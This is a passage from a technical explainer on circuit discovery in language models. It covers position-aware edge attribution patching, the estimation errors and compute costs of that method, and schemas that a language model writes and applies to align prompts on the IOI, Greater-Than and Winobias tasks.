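|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 3, 0, 1 | 2.09 | |
| value at token 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.09 | −2.00 |
| key at token 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 3, 0, 1 | 0.85 | −1.24 |
| query, for token 1 only | −1, 1, 0 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 3, 0, 1 | 0.51 | −1.57 |

If the metric is the logit difference, patching the value edge lowers the right answer's lead by about 2. Patching the key edge lowers it less because the head still puts 21% of its attention on token 1.

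The three scores add up to −4.81, although the head's whole output was only 2.09, so they are not shares of a total. Each score measures a different way of breaking the same link, and once the link is broken one way, breaking it another way has little further effect. Replacing the value and the key together changes the output by −1.87, a smaller change than the value patch alone produces, because the head then puts more of its weight on token 3.

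For keys, the idea comes from Kramár and colleagues, who recomputed the attention weights after replacing a key and multiplied the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to them. This gives the same number as PEAP's formula because a head's output is linear in its attention weights. Their score for a key sums its effects on all the later queries that attend to it, whereas PEAP keeps each effect as a separate edge.

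The two methods treat queries differently. Kramár and colleagues replace the whole query, so all of its attention scores change at once, while PEAP changes one score and holds the others fixed. PEAP can therefore make an irrelevant change look important. Suppose the counterfactual query lowers all three attention scores by 3, to −1, −2 and −3. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the weights stay the same and replacing the whole query has no effect. PEAP still gives the three query edges scores of −1.57, +0.63 and +0.10. When a head's query edges have large scores of opposite signs, it is worth replacing the whole query once to see whether anything changes.

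### The value-only shortcut

The value equation has a simpler form. Replacing a value leaves the attention weights alone, so the head's output changes by the attention weight times the change in the value. The score becomes

$$g_{\text{value}}=a_{t,t'}\,\big(W_O(v_{t'}^{*}-v_{t'})\big)^{\top}\nabla_{z_t}M(x)$$

In the example this is $0.665\times(-3)\times1=-2.00$, as before. The shortcut requires no new softmax, and for value edges it gives exactly PEAP's score. The loss comes from leaving out the key and query edges, as Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) do in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, their study of language models that grade text.

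A value-only search misses links when the task changes which tokens a head attends to. If token 1 had the same value in both prompts but a different key, the shortcut would score the link at zero, while the key edge would score −1.24. A value-only search could also miss links in the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, where the target word is identical in both prompts, so every value edge and key edge from that word to a later token scores exactly zero. A query edge can still have a nonzero score, because the query at a later token changes and may no longer match the target's key.

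This matters less for the Greater-Than circuit, which relies mostly on values, so a value-only search would probably find its main links. It matters more for IOI, because the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing the queries of the Name Mover Heads. A value-only search could still find the ordinary edges from the S-Inhibition Heads into those queries, but it would not show which name the queries make the Name Mover Heads attend to more or less. Leaving out key edges is a bigger problem for ordinary edges into keys at earlier tokens, which then have no path to the answer.

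*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) provides some evidence that values often carry most of the effect. It reports that holding the attention weights fixed preserved 0.90 of the effect of whole-state patching, which replaces an entire hidden state instead of one component's output. But that is an overall figure, and the remaining tenth could be concentrated in a few heads that the mechanism depends on. The figure also comes from a different kind of patch, so it doesn't show what share of PEAP's key and query edges a search can safely drop.

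An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a similar omission in attribution graphs, another kind of map of a model's computation. Earlier attribution graphs showed what attention heads carried between tokens, but not why the heads attended where they did. According to the article, this often kept the researchers from understanding the crux of a computation. A value-only circuit can likewise show that a name reached the last token without showing how the model chose that name.

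### Where the estimates go wrong

Recomputing the softmax avoids a serious error in gradient estimates when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token. A small change in the scores then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, but a large change can still redirect the head completely. In the example, raising the first score from 2 to 8 gives token 1 a weight of 0.999. A plain gradient estimate predicts that lowering this score to 0 would change the output by −0.03. The true change is −2.15, which PEAP's score for the key edge matches exactly.

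The gradient is just as misleading in the opposite case, when the attention weight starts small. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. A rise of 4.6 brings a weight of 0.01 to about one half, but the gradient at the starting point predicts only 0.06. An edge that acts through such a weight matters when the head ignores a token in the clean prompt but would attend to it in the counterfactual.

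Such errors are common in practice. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues compared each component's estimated rank with its true rank from patching. Many important components, especially queries and keys, had low estimates. Recomputing the softmax corrected most of the errors in the attention nodes they tested.

PEAP applies this correction only to cross-position edges. An ordinary edge into a query or key still uses EAP's formula, whose gradient passes back through the same softmax. In the example with a score of 8, the query edge between two tokens can therefore have a large score while all the ordinary edges into that query have scores close to zero. A search might find that it matters which token the head attends to, but miss the components that determine this. Recomputing the softmax for ordinary edges would take much more computation, because each head would need a separate calculation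 for every sender. GPT-2 small has 20,880 ordinary edges into queries and keys at each token, compared with 144 heads. EAP-IG is an inexact remedy that needs less computation.

After the head's output, PEAP uses a single gradient for the rest of the model. As in EAP, this works well for small changes and less well for large ones. It also doesn't solve the second problem that Kramár and colleagues identified. A component can affect the answer both directly and indirectly, through later layers, and the two effects can nearly cancel. A small error in estimating one of them can then make the total look far too small. Among the components that their remedy recovered, one had a direct effect 12.2 times its total effect.

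Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculates the scores each time and averages their absolute values. It needs one backward pass per layer, so 12 for GPT-2 small and 32 for Llama-3-8B. It should be straightforward to combine with PEAP, because it changes only $\nabla_{z_t}M$ and not the recomputed head outputs.

Even with perfect estimates, PEAP would still have a problem because it scores each edge on its own. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes attention self-repair, in which a head reads the same information from two tokens. If the attention score of one falls, the softmax moves the weight to the other, and the output barely changes. For example, with scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 3, 3 and 0, lowering either of the first two scores to 0 changes the output by only −0.03, but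 lowering both changes it by −0.97. PEAP would rank both key edges low, even though the head needs at least one of them.

Prompts that repeat a name or a number may well have this kind of redundancy. It affects value edges less. Replacing one of the two values in the example with 0 changes the output by −1.49, because the attention weights stay the same. A head with large value scores for two tokens but small key scores for both is therefore worth testing by changing both keys at once.

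Researchers can check individual scores by patching. PEAP already calculates the replaced output $z_t^{*}$ exactly, so they can substitute it for $z_t$ and run the rest of the model, which gives the true effect with one run per edge. Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution as a filter, starting with the highest estimates and confirming each by patching. They also patch random subsets of the remaining components to look for important ones that the filter missed.

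### Memory and running time

PEAP can use the same three passes per prompt pair as the plain EAP of Syed and colleagues. The two forward passes provide the clean and counterfactual queries, keys and values. The backward pass provides the gradients at the head outputs, and all heads in a layer share one gradient at each token because they add to the same residual stream. The 500 Greater-Than pairs that Haklay and colleagues used for discovery would therefore take 1,500 passes, while patching each of the 423,588 edges separately on every pair would take about 212 million runs.

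The extra work comes from recomputing the head outputs. Recalculating the softmax from scratch for every key and every later query takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues describe a faster method for keys, in which the number of operations grows only with the square of the length. Together with their correction for queries, this method takes less compute than two forward passes.

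The same saving is available for PEAP, since each key or query edge changes only one attention score. Let $a$ be the clean weight on token $t'$ and $\delta$ the change in its score. The other tokens keep their relative weights, so the output is always a mixture of the value at $t'$ and a fixed average of the rest. It follows that

$$a'=\frac{a\,e^{\delta}}{1-a+a\,e^{\delta}},\qquad z_t^{*}-z_t=\frac{a'-a}{1-a}\,\big(W_Ov_{t'}-z_t\big)$$

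For the key patch in the example, $a=0.665$ and $\delta=-2$, so $a'=0.212$. The change is $(-0.453/0.335)\times(3-2.09)=-1.24$, as in the table. A program can multiply $W_Ov_{t'}$ and $z_t$ by the gradient first and then work with scalars for each pair of tokens. It has to treat $a=1$ as a special case. For example, a head at the first token of the prompt can attend only to that token, so its key and query scores there are zero.

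This matters more for memory than for speed. Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 entries, so storing a replaced output vector for every pair of tokens in a 1,000-token prompt would take about 4 gigabytes for one head and one edge type, even at two bytes per number. The formula above avoids storing these vectors.

The scores take up little space for short prompts. At four bytes per score, a Greater-Than prompt needs 1.7 megabytes and an IOI prompt in Llama-3-8B needs about 103 megabytes. If all prompts have the same structure, the program can add each new set of scores to a running total and store only the total. Storing the scores separately for 500 of these IOI prompts would take more than 50 gigabytes. Long prompts need much more space even with a running total. At 1,000 tokens, the graph of GPT-2 small has 249 million edges and needs about 1 gigabyte, while that of Llama-3-8B has 3.1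 billion edges and needs about 12.5 gigabytes.

Haklay and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B in BF16, a 16-bit format that uses half the memory of 32-bit numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits. Subtracting two nearly equal outputs in this format can erase a small score. Calculating the change directly with the formula above in 32-bit numbers avoids that subtraction, but it can't restore precision already lost in the model's activations.

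Even the value-only shortcut is hard to run on larger models. Feldhus and colleagues traced models of up to 27 billion parameters and had to limit each task to between 100 and 500 prompt pairs, citing the quadratic scaling of attention and limited memory. For one task in Gemma-3-12B, they report about 1.46 million candidate edges. Their graph is much coarser than the one defined here, which would have about 940,000 ordinary edges at every token of that model. Edge counts from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies define edges the same way.

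Haklay and colleagues have released their code and built their experiments on TransformerLens, a library that gives access to a model's internal activations. Anyone who adapts the code or writes a new version can run two checks without knowing the right circuit. A 12-token prompt in GPT-2 small should produce 423,588 edges, and the three-token example should give −2.00, −1.24 and −1.57.

A stronger test uses the gradient that backpropagation calculates for each value. For any head and any token $t'$, the scores of all value edges leaving that token must satisfy

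$$\sum_{t\ge t'}g_{\text{value}}(t'\to t)=(v_{t'}^{*}-v_{t'})^{\top}\nabla_{v_{t'}}M(x)$$

The two sides come from different parts of the program and should agree up to rounding error. If they don't, the usual causes are a shifted token index, a wrong attention mask or a mix-up between heads. Keys and queries have no such identity because the softmax is not linear, so testing them requires patching a few edges and comparing the results. The sign also needs checking. PEAP subtracts the clean result from the patched one, so an edge that supports the right answer has a negative score, whereas Feldhus and colleagues start from the counterfactual prompt and estimate the effect of restoring the clean value.

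## Aligning prompts of different length with a schema

PEAP scores each prompt's edges separately, and longer prompts have more edges. Finding a circuit for a whole task means combining scores from hundreds of prompts, which requires first deciding which tokens correspond across prompts. Haklay and colleagues do this with a schema, an ordered list of roles that divides every prompt in a dataset into the same parts.

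### Lining up a pair, and lining up a dataset

Each clean prompt must align with its counterfactual before any scores can be combined. PEAP subtracts the activation at token $t$ of the clean prompt from the activation at token $t$ of the counterfactual. If the counterfactual replaces "Mary" with a two-token name, everything after the name moves one place to the right, and PEAP compares "gave" in the clean prompt with the second token of the new name. The scores then measure the shift as well as the missing information.

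Researchers avoid this by swapping tokens one for one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes counterfactuals for all four of its tasks through small changes that preserve the number of tokens. The tokens also need to have the same roles. The IOI counterfactual preserves both length and roles by reusing the clean prompt's template. Mean ablation has the same requirements.

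Aligning two examples is harder because neither was made from the other. The 15 IOI templates produce prompts of 14 to 20 tokens. Token 10 is the second "John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but it is "fun" in "Then, Mary and John had a lot of fun at the store. John gave a drink to". Averaging the scores at token 10 would combine scores for a name the circuit depends on with scores for a word it probably doesn't use.

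Before schemas, researchers handled this problem in two ways. One is full alignment, which means generating every prompt from a single template whose blanks always take the same number of tokens. In Greater-Than, for example, only the noun and the years change, so token 8 always holds the last two digits of the start year and the program can average scores token by token. Haklay and colleagues point out that earlier automated methods that could distinguish positions, including Kramár and colleagues' method, had been tried only in narrow or highly templated settings. The drawback of full alignment is that a circuit found on one template sentence may depend on its wording.

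The other answer is partial alignment, which matches a few key tokens and leaves the rest unaligned. Wang and colleagues did this with IO, S1, S1+1, S2 and End. One of their experiments also gives some support to matching tokens by role instead of by position number. They took the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads from prompts with a longer opening and put them into ordinary prompts, and the logit difference hardly changed (3.57 against 3.56). So these heads do not seem to pass on how far a name is from the start of the prompt. However, the distance between the two mentions of the subject was the same in both sets of prompts, and that distance varies across the templates.

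Partial alignment requires knowing the key tokens in advance. Wang and colleagues could choose theirs while tracing the circuit by hand, but an automated search restricted to five tokens can't find anything at other tokens.

### Spans and schemas

A schema extends partial alignment to the whole prompt. It lists $k$ spans in a fixed order, and each span is a run of consecutive tokens with one role. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, applying the schema means choosing boundaries

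$$0=b_0\le b_1\le\dots\le b_k=T$$

so that span $i$ holds tokens $b_{i-1}+1$ to $b_i$. Every token then belongs to exactly one span, and the spans come in the same order in every example. Their lengths are free to vary.

Haklay and colleagues wrote a schema of nine spans for IOI prompts in which the indirect object comes first. It fits the shortest and the longest templates equally well:

| Span | 14-token prompt | 20-token prompt |
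|---|---|---|
| Prefix | When | Then, |
| IO | Mary | Mary |
| and | and | and |
| S1 | John | John |
| S1+1 | went | were |
| action1 | to the store, | thinking about going to the store. |
| S2 | John | John |
| action2 | gave a drink | wanted to give a drink |
| to | to | to |

The tokens that matter in the hand-made circuit have their own spans, and only the prefix and the two actions vary in length.

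Two neighbouring boundaries may coincide, leaving the span between them empty. For example, an extra span before S2 for a time word would hold "afterwards" in "Then, Mary and John had a long argument, and afterwards John said to", but would be empty in most other prompts. Empty spans make a schema more flexible, but they lower the average scores of the edges attached to them. If an edge scores 4 whenever its span is present, and the span is present in one prompt out of four, the edge averages 1 over the dataset. This average is a fair estimate of the edge's effect on the dataset as a whole, but it understates the edge's importance in prompts that contain the time word.

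### The abstract graph

The search runs on an abstract graph that treats each span as one position, so a schema with $k$ spans gives the graph the model would have on a prompt of $k$ tokens. For the nine IOI spans, the abstract graph of GPT-2 small has 311,859 edges, while the real graphs have 500,234 edges for the 14-token prompt and 740,540 for the 20-token one. The program adds each prompt's scores to the same 311,859 totals, so it can discard the token-level scores as it goes.

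Each abstract edge stands for a set of real edges. If $e$ runs from component $u$ in span $s_1$ to component $v$ in span $s_2$, then for prompt $x$ with real edges $E_x$ the set is

$$f_{\mathcal S}^{x}(e)=\{(u_i,v_j)\in E_x : i\in s_1,\ j\in s_2\}$$

This is Haklay and colleagues' equation 7, apart from a slip in the printed version, which has the same component at both ends. Their equation 8 gives the score of the abstract edge. It adds up the scores of the real edges within each prompt and averages over the prompts in the dataset $D$:

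$$g_{\mathcal S}(e)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \sum_{e'\in f_{\mathcal S}^{x}(e)} g_x(e')$$

For example, suppose a dataset has two prompts, one about a "war" and one about the "Black Plague". In each, a span called Subject covers the event. An edge from an attention head to an MLP block inside this span scores 4 at "war" in the first prompt. In the second, it scores 3 at "Black" and −1 at "Plague", which sum to 2. The abstract edge's score is the average over the two prompts, $(4+2)/2=3$.

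Positive and negative scores again cancel, though on a smaller scale. The absolute scores add up to 4 in each prompt, so cancellation removes a quarter of the total. If "Plague" had scored −3, the second prompt would have contributed nothing. The circuit also has to keep or drop all the real edges behind an abstract edge together. Keeping this abstract edge means keeping one real edge in the first prompt and two in the second, including the one at "Plague" that works against the other.

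An ordinary edge in a span of $n$ tokens stands for $n$ real edges, while a cross-position edge between spans of $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens stands for $n_1n_2$, because each token of the later span can attend to each token of the earlier one. A value edge from action1 to action2 stands for 12 real edges in the 14-token prompt and 35 in the 20-token prompt. Small scores can add up over that many edges, so overestimation also returns.

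The search keeps or drops all the real edges behind an abstract edge together, and the signed sum estimates the effect of dropping them together. Taking absolute values before summing would prevent the cancellation, but the sum would no longer estimate that effect. If important effects cancel in the signed sum, the span is probably too wide.

Attention self-repair can make even the signed sum inaccurate for key edges. If the two interchangeable tokens from the earlier example are in one span, the abstract key edge scores about −0.05, although replacing both keys changes the head's output by −0.97. A program could avoid this by replacing all the keys in a span at once before recomputing the softmax, which would also require fewer softmaxes than equation 8.

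Scores can also cancel between examples, because equation 8 averages them with their signs. Feldhus and colleagues faced this problem when studying models that grade text. Their prompt pairs run in both directions, so the same edge can raise the rating in one pair and lower it in another. These effects would cancel in a plain sum, so the researchers corrected for the direction of each pair. This correction is less necessary for IOI and Greater-Than, because their counterfactuals always remove the support for the right answer.

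### Schemas for Greater-Than and Winobias

For Greater-Than, Haklay and colleagues used the word-level division of Hanna and colleagues, with one span for each of the 12 tokens, so the abstract graph is the same as the real one. The start year takes two spans, XX1 for the century and YY for the last two digits. A schema always depends on the tokenizer, and this one only works because GPT-2 splits the year there. Llama-3 splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so no token boundary separates "17" from "41".

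Winobias, a test of gender bias in coreference resolution (working out which person a pronoun refers to), needs a real schema. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test with 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations, split evenly between development and testing. In a typical sentence, "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", the situation makes it clear that "she" is the doctor. The pronoun's gender is irrelevant, so a system that chooses the nurse is relying on a stereotype. The three coreference systems that Zhao and colleagues tested scored an average of 21.1 points lower, out of 100, when the right answer went against the stereotype.

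Haklay and colleagues put the question to a language model by adding "The pronoun she refers to the" and looking at the next token. On sentences like the one about the doctor, Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped answer 64.8% of the time and the right one 34.5% of the time. With the two professions swapped, so that the nurse had too many apples, it was right 81.6% of the time. The researchers searched for the circuit using only prompts on which the model gave the biased answer, because they wanted to find the components responsible for the bias.

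Zhao and colleagues had written their sentences to a pattern, and Haklay and colleagues took most of the human-made schema from it:

| Tokens | Span |
|---|---|
| The doctor | correct answer |
| offered apples to | interacts with |
| the nurse | wrong answer |
| because | conjunction |
| she | pronoun1 |
| had too many of them | circumstances |
| . | dot |
| The / pronoun / she / refers / to / the | a separate span for each of the six tokens |

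The schema has 13 spans in all, for a prompt of 21 tokens.

Names such as "correct answer" describe a span's role in the task, so the same span can appear at different places in different sentences. In "The nurse offered apples to the doctor because she might like them", the pronoun again refers to the doctor, who now comes second. Haklay and colleagues put such sentences into a separate dataset, with the two answers swapped in the schema. Two answer orders, two pronouns, and sentences for and against the stereotype gave them eight datasets.

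### Why the order of names splits IOI in two

IOI has the same problem. Half of its prompts follow the pattern ABBA ("When Mary and John went to the store, John") and half follow BABA ("When John and Mary went to the store, John"). Attention only runs from later tokens to earlier ones, so a head at S1 can read from IO in an ABBA prompt but not in a BABA prompt, where IO comes later. An abstract edge from IO to S1 would therefore correspond to no real edges in half of the data. Haklay and colleagues instead wrote two schemas and searched each half separately.

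The BABA schema uses the label S1+1 twice, for "and" and for "went", although only "and" follows the subject in this pattern. The Greater-Than schema also has two spans called "the" and two called "year". A program should therefore identify spans by their place in the list, because in a dictionary keyed by name, spans with the same label would overwrite each other.

A single schema could cover both patterns if one span held both names, as in "Mary and John", but this would lose much of what makes the circuit understandable. When a head at End copies names, replacing the value at IO lowers the logit difference and replacing the value at S1 raises it, so the two scores partly cancel inside the merged span. Wang and colleagues found two Backup Name Mover Heads that attend equally to both names and copy both, and the cancellation could be almost complete for these heads.

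With the merged span, Equation 8 would also assign one mechanism, the link that the Previous Token Heads make from S1 to S1+1, to two different abstract edges. The link leaves the span in an ABBA prompt, where S1+1 is "went", but stays inside it in a BABA prompt, where S1+1 is "and".

Calling the spans "first name" and "second name" keeps the two tokens separate within a prompt, but each span then holds IO in half of the prompts and S1 in the other half. This is a serious problem because the S-Inhibition Heads rely heavily on the position of the subject's name. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which the two names were swapped, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so on average the model preferred the wrong name. Replacing the names with random ones while keeping their order reduced it only to 2.45.

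Using two schemas also has the drawback that each search has only half of the prompts. The fixed order may also be stricter than IOI requires, because the main links of the hand-made circuit run in the same direction in both patterns. They go from S1 to S1+1, from both of these to S2, and from S2 and IO to End. Haklay and colleagues suggest that later work could relax the fixed order.

### How wide a span should be

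There is no general rule for choosing spans, and Haklay and colleagues note that there is no gold standard to compare a schema with. A schema with one span for the whole prompt sums each ordinary edge's scores over all tokens, as pooled EAP does. A schema with one span per token keeps all positional detail, but it fits only fully aligned data.

For Greater-Than, Haklay and colleagues also tried a schema, written by a language model, that put all four digits of the start year into one span. Small circuits built with it were less faithful than those built with two spans, though the difference mattered less as the circuits grew. The likely reason is that the wide span makes the circuit include useless edges. Ordinary edges at "17" all score zero, so the wide span doesn't change the ranking of the edges at "41", but for each edge the circuit keeps at "41", it must also keep a copy at "17".

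Spans can't all be narrow, because a narrow span needs tokens that correspond across prompts. For example, cutting action1 into single tokens would match the comma in "to the store," with the "to" in "thinking about going to the store." It seems sensible to start with separate spans for the tokens that differ between the clean and counterfactual prompts, the token right after each of them, and the last token. The task information enters at the differing tokens, a head that looks one token back would write at the tokens right after them, and the model answers at the last token. Spans for the remaining tokens can be ordinary phrases.

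The token-level scores then show whether the division is good. If positive and negative scores largely cancel within a span, or one token of a long phrase has most of the score, the researcher should split the span. If an abstract edge is positive in some templates and negative in others, the span may combine two roles under one name. An edge whose score rises steadily with the length of its span is also suspect, since it may rank high because of the number of tokens. Saving the token-level scores lets the researcher try other boundaries without running the model again. For GPT-2 small, the scores for 500 IOI prompts take up about 1.2 gigabytes. A researcher who tries many schemas should evaluate the chosen one on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

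### Data that no ordered schema fits

Splitting a dataset by the order of the names works when there are few possible orders. Three names can appear in six orders, so 500 prompts would leave about 83 for each, and four names can appear in 24. In a language with free word order, there could easily be too many schemas for the data to support.

The number of roles can also vary, since conversations can have different numbers of turns and lists different numbers of items. A schema could have a span for each item in the longest list and leave the unused spans empty, but someone would still have to decide whether the last item of a short list corresponds to the last item of a long one or to the item with the same number. For addition, digits should line up from the right, because carrying starts there.

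The words that fill a role are not always consecutive. In "picked the box up", the verb surrounds its object, so a schema must either split the verb in two or group the object with it. Free-form requests, like those Cheng and colleagues used to study refusal, may share no roles except a beginning and an end.

Prompts that fit the same schema but that the model handles differently are the hardest cases to notice. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away. A schema with an optional span for the inserted sentence would fit both these prompts and the ordinary ones. But GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of the prompts with the insertion, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts, and the S-Inhibition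 Heads also attended to the second "Mary". When the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Prompts with either insertion have the same spans in the same order, so a researcher would have to compare the model's accuracy on them to find out that they shouldn't be averaged together.

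## Having a language model write and apply the schema

Writing a schema by hand requires knowledge of the task and often of the circuit, and someone then has to mark the spans in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both steps, but the circuits they searched for were in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B.

### From fifteen prompts to a whole dataset

The pipeline first draws three groups of five prompts from the dataset. Claude receives each group as lists of tokens and writes a schema for it. The instructions give the usual rules for a schema and add that the final token must have a span to itself. Claude also gives each span a unique title and a short description with examples. The instructions don't explain the task or include a sample schema, which might have influenced the choice of spans.

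Claude then sees all 15 prompts and the three candidate schemas, and merges the schemas into one. In a trial, it applies the merged schema to each prompt, and a program checks the results. If a result breaks a rule, the program reports the error and Claude tries again. After three failed attempts, the program moves on to the next prompt.

A schema passes the trial if it works on at least 80% of the prompts. Otherwise, the pipeline gives Claude feedback on what went wrong and the process starts again. The published rule is ambiguous at the boundary because it also rejects schemas that fail on 20% or more of the prompts. A schema that fails on exactly three of the 15 prompts meets both conditions, so anyone reimplementing the pipeline has to decide whether it passes.

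Next, Claude applies the accepted schema to the whole dataset, one prompt per call. With 500 prompts for discovery and 500 for evaluation, that takes at least 1,000 calls. Haklay and colleagues discarded invalid applications and counted a run as successful if at least 90% of its applications were valid. They ran the full pipeline three times in each setting and kept the run with the highest share of valid applications.

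### Telling the writer what the studied model uses

Claude sees only text, so it may divide the prompts in a way that makes sense to a reader but doesn't suit the model under study. For example, it had no information about GPT-2 small when it wrote the Greater-Than schema with the undivided start year.

Haklay and colleagues therefore added a mask that marks the tokens with the most influence on the studied model's answer. Each token first gets a saliency score, which is its embedding $e_t$ multiplied entry by entry by the gradient of the metric, reduced to a single number by taking the norm. A softmax turns the scores into shares, and the mask is 1 wherever a token's share exceeds $1/n$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens:

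$$s(t)=\lVert e_t\odot\nabla_{e_t}M(x)\rVert,\qquad m(t)=1\ \text{ if }\ \frac{e^{s(t)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{s(i)}}>\frac1n,\ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

For the five tokens of "from 1741 to 17", with invented scores, the threshold is 0.2:

| Token | Saliency $s$ | $e^{s}$ | Share | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 41 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.50 | 1 |
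| to | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 17 | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.23 | 1 |

Claude receives the mask along with the tokens and is instructed to give a token its own span if the mask marks that token, or its role, in many prompts. In this example, "17" and "41" of the start year have different mask values, which is a reason to separate them. With real masks, Claude split the year between these two tokens, as the human schema does.

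The mask depends on the scale of the scores. If all five scores were ten times as large, "41" would get almost all the softmax weight and the last "17" would no longer be marked. Gradients of a logit difference and of a probability difference can easily differ by that much, so masks from different tasks aren't directly comparable. Dividing the scores by their average before the softmax would fix this.

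A more basic limitation is that saliency measures the influence of the words that enter the model, not of what attention heads later write at those positions. Haklay and colleagues print the masks for five IOI prompts in which the subject comes first. Every name has a 1 in every prompt. The final "to", where the model makes its prediction, never has a 1, so the separate rule for the last token is necessary. The word "and" is the S1+1 token, where the Previous Token Heads of the hand-made circuit write. It has a 1 in only two prompts, but Claude still gave it a span.

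Haklay and colleagues also tried patching each token's embedding and adding up the attribution scores of all components at each token. Both methods led to very similar schemas but needed replacement activations from other text, so they kept using the gradient. When counterfactual prompts already exist, telling Claude which tokens differ between the two prompts would take even less computation. That would not work for Winobias, where the search used mean ablation.

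### Validity and correctness

An application is valid if it contains only the schema's spans, all of them and in the right order, and puts every token in exactly one span of consecutive tokens. A program can test this by checking the span titles and checking that the spans' token lists, joined in order, reproduce the prompt.

Checking correctness requires a person, so Haklay and colleagues had someone apply Claude's schema by hand to each template, then measured the share of spans in each prompt on which Claude and the human agreed. The table gives the reported figures and the lowest validity among the three runs, each without and with the mask.

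| Setting | Valid | Correct | Lowest validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI, indirect object first | 92.4% / 98.7% | 88.3% / 86.8% | 48.1% / 65.2% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI, subject first | 98.0% / 93.7% | 91.7% / 88.5% | 55.1% / 87.5% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98.8% / 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, IOI, indirect object first | 99.9% / 96.1% | 96.0% / 96.3% | 96.7% / 88.1% |
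| Llama-3-8B, IOI, subject first | 95.1% / 98.2% | 81.5% / 92.3% | 62.6% / 95.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias, right answer first | 98.5% / 96.5% | 89.0% / 98.6% | 77.6% / 71.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias, right answer second | 99.9% / 98.2% | 97.9% / 95.4% | 76.6% / 58.7% |

The reported validities make the pipeline look more dependable than it was. The best runs average about 98%, but all 42 runs average 89%, and 14 of them missed the 90% threshold. If runs fail independently at that rate, all three runs in a set would fail about 1 time in 27, which is consistent with the researchers' experience that three runs were usually enough.

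Three of the reported validities don't match the best of the three runs. The 93.7% is from a third run, although the first reached 98.4%, and the 96.1% and 95.1% for Llama-3-8B seem to be swapped. According to a caption, the main experiments used the first run in each setting, but one of those runs had a validity of 48.1%.

A schema could pass the trial at 80% and still fit only half of the dataset because the trial reuses the 15 prompts from which Claude wrote the schema, so it is not an independent test. Fifteen random draws from the 15 IOI templates also cover only about ten of them on average. The five IOI prompts that Haklay and colleagues print come from three templates, and all begin with "Then". Choosing one prompt per template would cover all 15 templates without using more prompts. For data without templates, the researcher could at least choose prompts of different lengths.

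Average correctness is also hard to interpret. Moving one boundary in a ten-span schema changes two spans, so the prompt scores 80%. The lowest figure in the table, 81.5%, could mean one misplaced boundary in nearly every prompt or serious errors in a few. Errors also differ in severity, since misplacing a name could ruin the search but misplacing a comma probably does little damage.

Neither measure shows whether the schema itself is any good. The Greater-Than schema with the undivided year scored 100% on both. Another schema, which Haklay and colleagues print as an example, puts "Jason and Crystal" in a single span. Claude applied it without error, even though it mixes the two names that an IOI circuit has to tell apart.

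### Valid but wrong

The automatic filter can't catch an application that follows all the formal rules but gives tokens the wrong roles. The example below applies Claude's schema for IOI prompts with the subject first to one of the printed prompts in two ways, both valid under those rules.

| Span | Correct | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Time Marker | Then, | Then, |
| First Person | Jessica | Jessica |
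| Conjunction | and | and |
| Second Person | Elizabeth | Elizabeth |
| Main Event | went to the office | went to the office |
| Punctuation | . | . |
| Time Transition | (empty) | Jessica |
| Active Person | Jessica | gave |
| Secondary Action | gave a drink | a drink |
| Final Preposition | to | to |

The invented wrong version scores 70% for correctness and misplaces S2, one of the most important tokens in the prompt. Suppose this happened in a quarter of the prompts, and an edge scores 4 at S2 and 0 at "gave". The edge would average 3 in its correct span, and a second edge would appear under Time Transition with an average of 1. The evaluation uses the same spans, so it would also keep or ablate the edge at the wrong token in those prompts.

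The pipeline may encourage this error. It allows empty spans only after several attempts have failed, so that Claude doesn't leave a span empty without good reason. But a prompt with no time word can pass on the first attempt if Claude fills Time Transition with whatever token comes next. It would be safer to mark some spans as optional in the schema and let only those be empty from the start.

Haklay and colleagues keep incorrect applications in the data because no general program can identify them, and they expect the resulting circuits to be less faithful. But a researcher can find many of these errors by checking a few prompts. If 5% of the prompts contain an error, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Grouping the applications by the number of tokens in each span is more efficient. If every word that fills a template's blanks is a single token, all prompts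 from that template should have the same pattern of token counts, so the researcher only needs to check one prompt for each pattern and look closely at the rare patterns.

Synthetic datasets allow a further check, because the position of each name or profession is known from the program that generated the prompts. The check can test whether the second mention of the subject always falls in the same span. It doesn't verify every boundary, but it covers the tokens most likely to matter.

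### What dropping prompts and picking runs can do to the result

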